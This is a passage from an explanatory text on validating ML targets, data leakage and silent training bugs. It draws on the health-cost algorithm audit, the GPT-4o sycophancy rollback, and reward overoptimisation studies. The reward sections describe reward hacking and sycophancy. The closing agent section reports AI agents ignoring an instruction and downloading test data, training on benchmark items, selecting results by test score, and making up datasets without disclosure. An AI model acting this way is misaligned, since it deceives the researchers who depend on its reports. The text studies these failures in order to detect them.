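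The test failed when Y was health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia at the same score. The health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as poor transport, competing demands from work, distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Because of this gap in spending, an accurate prediction of cost ranked Black patients too low on need.

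To estimate how much this affected selection, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models in the same way on different labels. For each model, the table shows what the highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for.

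| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the share was still well below the simulated 46.5%. This is probably in part because the simulation used patients' recorded illnesses, which a model has to predict. If a team trying to fix such a system compared these models by how well they find costly patients (the first column), it would keep the cost model and reject the one that finds the most illness.

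The algorithm would almost certainly have passed the vendor's own tests. Cost was the standard label in the industry, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it too measured accuracy by cost. Even a test for racial bias would have shown little bias if it compared predicted with actual spending.

The researchers could do the audit because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, along with diagnoses and laboratory results for the same patients. Outsiders rarely get all of this. The vendor had enough of it to repeat the analysis on 3,695,943 patients in its own national data, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The vendor could have made this comparison at any time, so the blindness was incidental in Bajaj's terms. The vendor and the researchers then tried a label that combined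 health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

### A procedure for checking a target

The audit suggests a procedure that works for other targets too.

1. Write the decision and the construct in one sentence. "We will offer 100 places to the patients with the greatest need for extra care" is specific enough to check, whereas "we will predict risk" omits what the risk is of. The sentence has to include the decision because a proxy can suit one use and not another. Future cost is exactly the right target for an insurer that wants to know how much money to set aside. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, offer questions for this stage, drawn from the theory of construct validity, and want teams to document their answers.

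2. List the ways the label can differ from the construct. It helps to trace how a record comes to exist. A medical cost appears only if a patient seeks care, gets an appointment, receives treatment and the provider bills for it. A sick person can drop out at any of these steps and look healthy in the data.

3. Obtain a more direct measure for a sample of cases. It can be far too expensive to use for training, such as a clinical examination or a phone call to a customer. It should come from a different process than the label, or it may contain the same errors. The sample must include cases that the model would reject.

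4. Compare the label with the direct measure at the decision threshold, and separately for each group that might have a different relation to the label. An average over everyone is dominated by easy cases.

5. Retrain on alternative labels and judge all the resulting models by the direct measure, not by the old label.

In a made-up example, two clinics each have 1,000 patients and 100 places. Each trains a model to predict next year's cost and enrols the 100 patients with the highest scores, of whom 80 turn out to be among the 100 costliest. Each model is wrong about 20 patients it selected and 20 it left out, so both are 96% accurate at identifying the costliest patients. At clinic A, sick patients generally get treatment, and 90 of the 100 costliest patients are also among the 100 neediest. At clinic B, many sick patients rarely see a doctor, and only 60 of the costliest are among the neediest.

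| | Patients at each clinic | Neediest at clinic A | Neediest at clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled, among the costliest 100 | 80 | 72 | 48 |
| Enrolled, not among the costliest | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Not enrolled, among the costliest 100 | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Not enrolled, not among the costliest | 880 | 8 | 36 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **100** | **100** |

Clinic A's programme misses 26 of its 100 neediest patients and clinic B's misses 48, yet the two models score the same on every test that uses cost as the target. Overall accuracy measured against need would not look alarming either, at 94.8% for clinic A and 90.4% for clinic B, because most patients at both clinics are healthy and any sensible model would correctly leave them out. This is why the fourth step is to look at the threshold.

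A programme can miss some groups of patients more often than its overall miss rate suggests. Suppose 30 of clinic B's 100 neediest patients live far away, and the programme reaches 6 of them and 46 of the other 70. It misses 80% of the distant patients and 34% of the rest.

Clinic B doesn't have this table, because nobody has measured need. It could ask nurses to examine a random 200 of the 900 patients outside the programme, using a fixed criterion for high need. If 11 met the criterion, the clinic would estimate that the programme had missed about 50 high-need patients (11 × 4.5), with a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 75. That estimate is imprecise but enough to show that something is badly wrong. Examining only the enrolled patients would show how many places went to people with less need, but not how many high-need patients the programme had missed.

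If clinic B then trained a model on need and the model found 80 of the 100 neediest patients, the number missed would fall from 48 to 20.

### When the target is a reward

A reward in reinforcement learning is also a proxy, and usually a more fragile one. A cost model can only rank the patients it receives, but reinforcement learning changes a language model's answers to raise the reward. Training therefore tends to produce answers for which the reward differs from what it is meant to measure.

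OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI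 called it an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage. These measures overlapped with the new reward signal, so they were likely to share its bias, much as a test against cost would have shared the error in the health-care label.

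Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-release evaluation for it. It chose to rely on its good numbers over the testers' vague impression.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

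OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain updates early. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days before, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Weighting long-term satisfaction changes the target, while most of the other changes improve the chance of catching a bad one. The blogger Willison (2025) compared the longer account to a good outage post-mortem, but for a personality bug.

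### How far a team can optimise a reward

A reward that is good enough at the start of training can become misleading later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score, the gold reward, as correct. They trained smaller proxy models on pairs of answers labelled by the large model, then optimised a language model against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the gold reward first rose and then fell.

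One method they used was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With d as its square root, the gold reward R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

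reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Given more answers than that, the proxy would pick worse ones on average. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then fit the results of a test that went up to n = 60,000.

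Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z. For answers with proxy score x, the expected gold score is

E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If X and Z have equal variance, the gold score rises by half a point for each extra point of proxy score, so it never falls. If it does fall, the errors have some other structure. For example, they may be larger among the unusual answers that optimisation finds. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the proxy's accuracy among high-quality answers, where optimisation ends up, matters more than its average accuracy. The same reasoning supports checking a cost label at the enrolment threshold.

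How far a team can safely optimise against a proxy depends on how much data it used to train the proxy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the gain that is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human-style comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation brings no further gain in theory and risks a decline in practice. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, and the best gold reward closely followed √log M. For their smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the gain grows slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. They tested best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, not actual training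 runs.

Both studies treat the gold model as the truth and train the proxies on its labels. The gap they measure between the proxies and the gold model comes from limited data and imperfect learning, and more data narrows it. But the thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT were themselves a poor guide to what OpenAI wanted. More ratings would have produced a better model of which answers users rate highly, including sycophantic ones.

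Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models on medical and science questions using rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a grader model checks off. With a weak grader, many rewards were mistakes. Early in training, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the medical model had newly earned credit, and this share rose to 65% as training continued. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

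However, the strong grader did not fix the rubric. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Over 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

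The same run kept improving on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three quarters of its weight rewards answers for including particular content, so it was a weak check for this fault. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their judges are also models and may share blind spots, and they trained only once in each setting. Having doctors rate a sample of answers without a rubric would be a stronger check.

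For rewards, the team therefore needs to repeat the comparison with a separate measure throughout training. In one medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. A team that watched only the proxy would have trained for another 360 steps and ended with a worse model. A penalty for moving away from the original model is a common safeguard, but Gao and colleagues found that in their setup it acted like stopping early, so the team still has to know when to stop.

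### Whether a better label exists

The procedure ends by trying other labels, which assumes that a good one exists. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that many decisions about people have no good label. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then deciding what happens to that person based on the prediction. One example is a tool that helps a judge decide on release before trial by predicting whether the defendant will reoffend. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential applications, and found at least partial evidence that seven objections apply to all eight.

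Wang and colleagues object that the target a model predicts can differ from what its developers care about. In their fictional example, a state replaces its minimum driving age with a model of accident risk. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model to predict speeding violations instead. They could look for a better label, but Wang and colleagues think such problems are inherent in the method, which is attractive because it replaces a long argument about goals with one measurable outcome. Adding more goals to the target would reopen that argument, because somebody would have to decide how to weigh them.

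Another objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court that sets higher bail because it predicts reoffending may make reoffending more likely. The care programme has a similar weakness even if its model predicts health, because places should go to the patients who would benefit most, and health systems only assume that these are the sickest. Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate and that developers should have to justify them, instead of critics having to prove harm.

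The natural reply is that a flawed proxy may still be better than the decision it replaces. Wang and colleagues set out much of this case themselves: human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased, while official rules tend to have vague goals and crude categories, and governments seldom test whether the rules work.

The data from Obermeyer and colleagues allow a partial test. The patients actually enrolled made up 1.3% of the sample and had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. Enrolling the same number by highest predicted cost would have covered 4.7% of the conditions, and enrolling by worst predicted health would have covered 7.6%. Even predicted cost, the wrong target, would have reached more illness than the existing process, although the share of Black patients would have fallen from 19.2% to 17.2%. This supports the reply only weakly, because doctors in the existing process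 were responding to the algorithm's cost scores, and the simulations ignore many practical reasons why a patient might not enrol.

The reply is right to compare the model with the existing decision, but both have to be measured against the construct. A developer who has measured only accuracy on the proxy can't claim that the model does better. This supports Wang and colleagues on who should carry the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that no system could meet it. They also point out that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning, so beating human judgement does not by itself justify a complex model.

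### When no better measure exists

Even a fairly direct measure has errors. Doctors can diagnose chronic conditions only in patients who come in, and Black patients in the hospital's data had fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.31 versus 4.94), despite being sicker. If this left more of their illnesses undiagnosed, the count of chronic conditions understates the racial gap in health. An imperfect measure is still useful when its likely error would make a gap look smaller, because any gap it shows is then probably real.

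Checking the target is harder when it can only be compared with other proxies of similar quality. If two proxies disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Their agreement is reassuring only if they would go wrong for different reasons.

For some decisions, the relevant outcome can't be observed. If a court detains someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended after release. For other decisions, such as choosing the families who most "deserve" assistance, people disagree about what the target means, and no measurement will settle that disagreement.

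In these cases the team can complete only the first two steps of the procedure and cannot estimate b, the disagreement between proxy and construct. The team can still describe the output accurately. If a doctor's screen labels a score "predicted cost" instead of "health risk", the doctor at least has a reason to look for sick patients with low scores.

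## Checking the data and the split between training and test

A team that chooses the right target can still train on faulty data, and most data errors, like a wrong target, raise no exception. If a faulty step drops a third of the customers, the program fits a model to the rest. If it blanks part of a column, a later step usually fills the gaps with an average. The team gets a working model with an accuracy of, say, 78%, and has no way to see that clean data might have given 81%.

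Leakage is a data error that gives the model information in training or testing that it would not have in real use, so the test score is higher than the team will get in practice. Engineers look for a bug when a score falls, but when it rises they tend to assume that their latest idea worked. They also build many versions and keep the one with the highest score, so an error that raises the score is likely to end up in the final model.

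*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple program that contains no language model. To predict deaths in hospital from simulated records, the program added one feature (an input column) at a time, each time choosing the one that improved the score most. Three of the columns held information that a hospital has only after the prediction is made. The program picked all three in all ten runs, and usually added the first of them at about the third step.

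### How leakage gets in

The most basic error is to test a model on its training data. Most teams know to avoid this, but test data can also influence training through data preparation. Teams fill in missing values, select promising features and sometimes copy rare cases so the model trains on more of them. If they copy cases before setting aside the test rows, copies of the same case end up in both the training and test sets, and the team tests the model on rows that were also in its training data.

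Duplicates that were already in the database inflate the test score too. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test rows also appear in the training data. A model that has memorised those 200 and is right on 70% of the others will score 76%.

Some features are not available when the model has to make its prediction. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure. A doctor would not have that information for a new patient, and would not need the prediction for a patient already taking the drugs.

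Rows that are ordered in time or related to each other cause a similar problem. If a team forecasts daily sales but splits its rows at random, the model will train on some days in June and be tested on days in May, so it learns from the future. One study of tissue images claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but it put different images of the same patient in the training and test sets.

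Finally, the test set may come from the wrong population. Kapoor and Narayanan cite autism research that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. They count this as leakage, though they acknowledge that earlier classifications did not. It doesn't fit the usual definition well, because the model receives no information it shouldn't have, but it also inflates the score.

### Leakage in published science

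Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had looked for such errors in their own fields. In 2023 they had 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. The project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, lists 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers as of its last update in May 2024.

These counts don't give a rate for science as a whole. Some entries report on a single flawed paper, and researchers probably review a field more often when they already suspect a problem. Among the larger reviews, the share of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in neuroimaging to 156 of 171 in law. The total is a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suspect the total is a vast underestimate.

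Kapoor and Narayanan also examined civil war prediction in detail. Political scientists had begun to use complex models such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and several papers reported that these predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older method that adds up weighted inputs. From 124 papers, Kapoor and Narayanan selected the 12 that predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared all their code and data. They found errors in four, which were the only four that claimed complex models were superior. All four had appeared in leading journals.

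Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, wrongly reused a dataset whose missing values had been filled in this way. Kaufman and colleagues used features that were proxies for the outcome.

After correction, the complex models had no higher AUC than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, Wang's, their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The leaks had also raised the AUC of logistic regression, but by less than they raised that of the complex models.

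Four papers are a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if leaks produce striking results and striking results get published. The results in the other eight papers were not all reliable either. One of those papers reported an AUC of 0.85 on test data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war, and Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95.

According to the Princeton University website, nobody could have caught the four errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose a 21-question form on which researchers justify their split, their features and their choice of test population. They report that the form would have revealed all four errors, though they already knew the errors when they tried it.

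### When each feature becomes known

Before training a model, a team can define the moment of prediction and write down when each feature becomes available. If the prediction happens at time t, Bao and colleagues allow a feature that becomes known at time tⱼ only if tⱼ ≤ t. The table applies this rule to a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital.

| Feature | When it becomes known | Allowed at admission? | Allowed 24 hours later? |
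|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Before admission | Yes | Yes |
| First blood test | Within a day of admission | No | Yes |
| All procedures during the stay | At discharge | No | No |
| Length of stay | At discharge | No | No |
| Score computed from age and length of stay | At discharge | No | No |

A computed feature is available only once all its inputs are, so the score in the last row fails. The relevant time is when an entry reaches the database, which can be later than the event it records. For example, a patient may arrive with pneumonia, but the hospital may not enter the diagnosis code until discharge. If nobody can say where a feature came from, the team should leave it out.

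Searching for suspicious column names is a poor substitute for checking the columns' recorded origins. A filter based on names caught the leak in all ten runs until Bao and colleagues renamed the leaking columns, for instance calling length of stay a "severity index". After that, the filter caught it in none, while a check based on recorded origins still caught it in all ten. The origin check relies on those records being accurate.

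*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends reconstructing historical data as it stood at the time of the forecast, with only the revisions published by then. If a statistics office published a growth figure in April and revised it in July, a test of a forecast for May has to use the April figure.

### Splitting by time and by entity

The split should imitate how people will use the model. If the model will predict the future, every test row should be later than every training row. Sometimes the team also needs to leave a gap between the training and test rows. For example, a hospital that predicts readmission within 30 days doesn't yet know the outcomes for patients discharged in the last 30 days, so a model trained on 1 June should not use those outcomes.

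If the model will be used on new people, all the rows from one person belong in the same set, either training or test. The same applies to other entities, such as hospitals, laboratories or companies. But a model for existing patients may legitimately use their earlier visits to predict later ones, so a split by time would be enough.

Splitting by both time and entity usually means discarding some data, such as the early visits of the test patients. The score will often fall, but the lower score is a better estimate of performance on new data.

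The team can then search for duplicates across the split. Comparing rows finds exact copies easily. For near-copies, such as the same photograph at two sizes, a program can find the most similar training example for each test example and list the closest pairs for somebody to inspect. In *bioLeak*, which describes a software package for leakage checks in biomedical research, Korkmaz (2026) notes that the measure of similarity and the cutoff are design choices, not a statistical test. The team can therefore score the model with and without the suspicious test rows. If accuracy falls from 76% to 70% without them, those rows were raising the score.

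### Joins and changed fields

Pipelines often combine tables with a join, which matches rows on a shared key such as a customer number. Joins are one of the easiest places to lose data. Depending on the kind of join, rows without a match either disappear or stay with blank fields, and neither result raises an error.

Siddharth Arun, a former data engineer at the advertising-data company InMarket, reports in *Most pipeline monitoring checks if the job ran* (VentureBeat, September 2026) that an advertising network renamed a field in the data it supplied. The pipeline used that field as a join key, so records stopped matching. For 11 days every job finished without an error while the audience counts, which clients used to plan their spending, were 40% wrong. The company found out when a client noticed that a campaign was performing badly.

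One engineer recalled a second incident, in which the folder for a day's data existed but was empty. The job processed nothing, wrote an empty result and reported success, and three days of data disappeared before anyone noticed. The figures are his own, but this is an ordinary way for a job to fail.

Arun now compares incoming fields with a registry of expected ones before any other step runs, which would have caught the renamed field at once. He also tracks the number and size of files and the audience counts. The counts may be a weak signal on their own, because he says a 40% drop can be mistaken for normal variation for days. The share of records matched in the join should be steadier, since it does not depend on how busy the day was.

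Comparing row counts before and after a join catches some errors but misses others. Suppose each of 10,000 purchases should match one customer. If 400 match no customer and disappear, while another 400 match two customer records each and appear twice, the output still has 10,000 rows. The program should also check that no purchase number is missing or repeated. Such a rule is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every correct run and that a program can check automatically.

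The program should also compare each column's range, average and share of blanks with their values before the join and on earlier days. If a supplier switches from dollars to cents, the average price rises a hundredfold. A time-zone error of five hours is harder to catch, because every timestamp remains plausible. It would show up in hourly event counts as a morning peak at the wrong time.

### Removing the strongest feature

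To check for a leak after training a model, the team can remove the feature that contributes most and train again. Korkmaz simulated 40 people with three measurements each and features that were mostly noise. When he kept each person's rows on the same side of the split, the model had an AUC of 0.54, close to chance. He then added a column with each person's average outcome, and the AUC rose to 0.92 with the same split, so a correct split had not prevented the leak. Removing that column would bring the score back down.

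A large drop in performance after removing a feature is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove leakage, because a legitimate feature can also be very informative. The team has to check the table of dates and find out how the column gets its values. A small drop doesn't rule out leakage, because another feature may carry the same information. If length of stay and the number of meals served both reveal when a patient left, the model can still use one after the other is removed. It is safer to remove all the features from the same source together.

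The choice of score also affects how easy a leak is to notice. On real records from 430,731 hospital admissions, Bao and colleagues found that leaking features raised the AUC by only 0.07 but raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.38. The second measure depends on how many of the patients the model flags actually die, which is a more demanding standard when, as here, only 2% of patients die. A team that looked only at the AUC could easily mistake the leak for a modest improvement.

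### Shuffling the labels

Another check is to shuffle the labels at random among the rows and run the whole pipeline again. Shuffling destroys any real relation between features and outcome, so a sound pipeline should score no better than chance. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who don't program, suggests a version of this check when a score is higher than expected. A leak may also produce a good score that isn't surprising, so it makes sense to run the check routinely.

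Suppose a clinic tries to predict whether a disease will flare up after each visit. Flare-ups follow half the visits, at random, so no model can beat 50% accuracy on new visits. The table shows the accuracy the clinic would measure with different faults.

| Fault | Accuracy with real labels | Accuracy with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| The code tries 1,000 useless models on 100 test visits and reports the best | About 66% | About 66% |
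| The code computes each patient's flare-up rate over three visits, including the one it is predicting | 75% | 75% |
| The database contains a drug prescribed after flare-ups, which matches the outcome on 95% of visits | 95% | 50% |

A useless model gets 50 of the 100 test visits right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of 1,000 such models will typically get about 66 right, a little over three standard deviations above the average. The best of 1,000 will typically score about as well with shuffled labels, so the check exposes the fault. The check also exposes the leak in the flare-up rate. The rate predicts the right answer unless both of the patient's other visits had the opposite outcome, which happens a quarter of the time. The code recomputes the rate from the new labels after the shuffle, so the leak comes back.

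The drug column is different because it is already in the database. Shuffling changes the labels but not the column, so the two now agree only by chance and accuracy falls to 50%. A model with no leak and a real accuracy of 80% would also fall to 50%, so the check misses the drug column, even though it is the worst leak in the table. Shuffling exposes code that uses the test labels, but it misses stored features that already encode the outcome. It usually misses duplicate rows in the original data too, because each copy gets its own random label.

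The shuffle has to come before every step that uses labels. If the clinic shuffled after computing the flare-up rate, the third fault would also look clean. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) measured the effect of leaving out one such step, model selection. When the researchers repeated model selection for each shuffle, the average AUC on shuffled labels was 0.044 higher than when they kept the original selection. They also caution that a clean result does not prove there is no leakage.

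One shuffle is not enough with a small test set, because a single result on 100 visits could easily be 55% by chance. The average of 20 shuffles should usually be within about two points of 50%.

Some software instead uses shuffling to test whether the real score is higher than the scores after shuffling. A model with genuine predictive power and one that depends on the drug column both pass this test, so Korkmaz treats it as one piece of evidence among several.

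### When an automated agent does the analysis

Language-model agents can now write and run the code for a whole study. They can try hundreds of versions of an analysis in a day, which gives them more chances to get a good result through a leak or luck.

Bao and colleagues asked agents to build the model of hospital deaths. In tests from September 2026, agents using GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each chose leaking features in 10 of 10 runs when told only to maximise the score. When the instructions included one more sentence, to predict at admission and use no later information, neither chose leaking features in any of 10 runs. The agents had mostly followed an incomplete specification. In tests the month before, two older models leaked in 9 and 4 of 10 runs despite the same instruction, although the full records of those runs are missing.

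Newer systems do not always follow instructions either. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) report that their research agent downloaded the held-out test data for a protein task although they had told it not to. They returned to a state saved before the download, blocked the relevant addresses and reran the later work. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents trained language models, the most common violation was training on the benchmark's own questions.

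Agents can also distort a result without giving the model any forbidden data. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that take research from idea to finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a classification task and secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that no honest method should score much above 80% or 70%. Three runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%. The researchers found no sign that either system had trained on the test data, but both sometimes used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and did not always say so in the papers they wrote.

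Luo and colleagues then examined how the systems choose which experiment to report. They gave each system five candidates, ranked by their training and validation scores, and reversed the order of the test scores so that the worst candidate appeared best on the test. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate in 49% of trials, up from none, and Agent Laboratory picked it in 10%, up from 1%.

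This shows that test scores influence the choice, but not how much that influence inflates a typical result. If five models all have a true accuracy of 70%, the best score among them will be about five points too high on 100 test cases, but only about half a point too high on the 10,000 that Luo and colleagues used. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites their study as evidence that AI research systems frequently select results in this way without human direction, but the experiment with reversed scores cannot establish how often this happens.

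Evidence from social science is mixed. Social scientists often treat a result as significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect, is below 0.05. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) had agents repeat a well-known employment study and found that their p-values bunched just below 0.05, mostly because the agents searched through different specifications. This behaviour varied with the model and the context. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to pick the defensible analysis that best supported a hypothesis. The estimates barely changed, but one agent became more likely to conclude that the hypothesis was right.

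Reviewers are more likely to find these problems if they see the code and logs as well as the paper. For each of four faults, Luo and colleagues had a language model review 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the code and the logs of every step. For leakage, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%, but the researchers had planted the leaks by hand and edited the logs to match, so natural leaks may be harder to find.

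Even then, the reviewer raised a false alarm on 22% of the projects without leakage. If 10 of 100 real projects had leaks, it would flag about 8 of them and about 20 of the 90 without leaks. A person would then have to check about 28 projects instead of 100.

Queen and colleagues ran a similar test with eight human reviewers, who had an hour to find errors that the researchers had planted in a paper. Four had the paper and code, and the other four also had the full research records and an AI assistant that could search them. In the first group, 1 of 21 reported findings matched a planted error, compared with 14 of 33 in the second. The groups were tiny, the developers were testing their own product, and the design can't separate the benefit of the records from that of the assistant.

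A separate test without human reviewers better isolates the effect of the records. Queen and colleagues had an AI auditor look for altered claims in the agent's reports and scored it by F1, which is 1 only if the auditor finds every altered claim and raises no false alarms. It scored 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with the report alone. The records also had to be well organised. With another system's logs, all three auditors missed that someone had deleted the report's warning about the agent using the same validation data both to choose its model and to evaluate it. The evidence was in the logs, but scattered across separate experiments.

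## Checking that training computed what was intended

A team with the right target and clean data still depends on its training code to follow the specification. People outside the team wrote most of that code, and it can depart from the specification without raising an error. Engineers usually judge a training run by its loss, and if the loss falls smoothly, they tend to assume the code works.

### Why a falling loss is weak evidence

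Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, in many small steps. At each step the program computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter increased, and then moves the parameters the opposite way. Let w be the parameters, g the correct gradient, h the gradient that the code actually uses and η the size of the step. For a small step, the new loss is approximately

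L(w − ηh) ≈ L(w) − η(g · h),

where g · h is the sum of the products of matching entries. The loss falls whenever g · h is positive, so h only has to point in roughly the same direction as g.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the correct gradient, g, is (3, 4). If the code is correct, the gradient it applies, h, is also (3, 4), and g · h is 9 + 16 = 25. If a bug freezes the second parameter, h is (3, 0) and g · h is 9, so the loss still falls, but at about a third of the speed. If a bug swaps the two entries, h is (4, 3) and g · h is 24, so at this step the loss falls almost as fast as it should. The damage may appear only later, as a final loss that is somewhat too high. The team can't recognise this in a new model because nobody knows what loss a correct run would have reached.

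Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, trained two versions of a language model, one correct and one with a real bug. When the program split the model across several GPUs (the chips used for training), the bug made it look up the wrong internal codes for some words. The losses of the two runs differed by 3% only after more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes. A team with only the buggy run would have had no correct loss to compare it with.

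Automatic alarms on the loss do little better. In *Training with Confidence* (2025), Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced 20 real training errors that had raised no exception, then tested alarms for sudden spikes, stalled progress and statistical anomalies in the loss, accuracy and gradient size. Together the alarms detected two of the errors, both cases in which the model had stopped learning entirely. The anomaly alarms also went off throughout healthy runs, partly because a loss that drops quickly looks anomalous. People can be slow to notice even a clear signal. When Bloomberg trained its language model BloombergGPT, the loss stayed flat for seven days before a developer noticed.

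### A clipping error in BLOOM-176B

In 2022, Hugging Face trained BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion parameters, for three and a half months on 384 GPUs. A model of this size does not fit on one GPU, so the software split most of its layers across a group of GPUs. The LayerNorm layers, which rescale values between the other layers, hold less than 1% of the weights, so each GPU in the group kept a full copy of them. These copies should have stayed identical, since they started out the same and should have received the same updates.

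The run also used gradient clipping, which shrinks a gradient when it is too large. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues report that, because of a bug, the optimiser (the component that updates the parameters) clipped the copied layers' gradients only on the first GPU. Suppose clipping should reduce a gradient of 2 to 1, and the step size is 0.01. Under the simplest update rule, the first GPU changes its copy of the weight by 0.01 and the others change theirs by 0.02, so the copies differ after one step.

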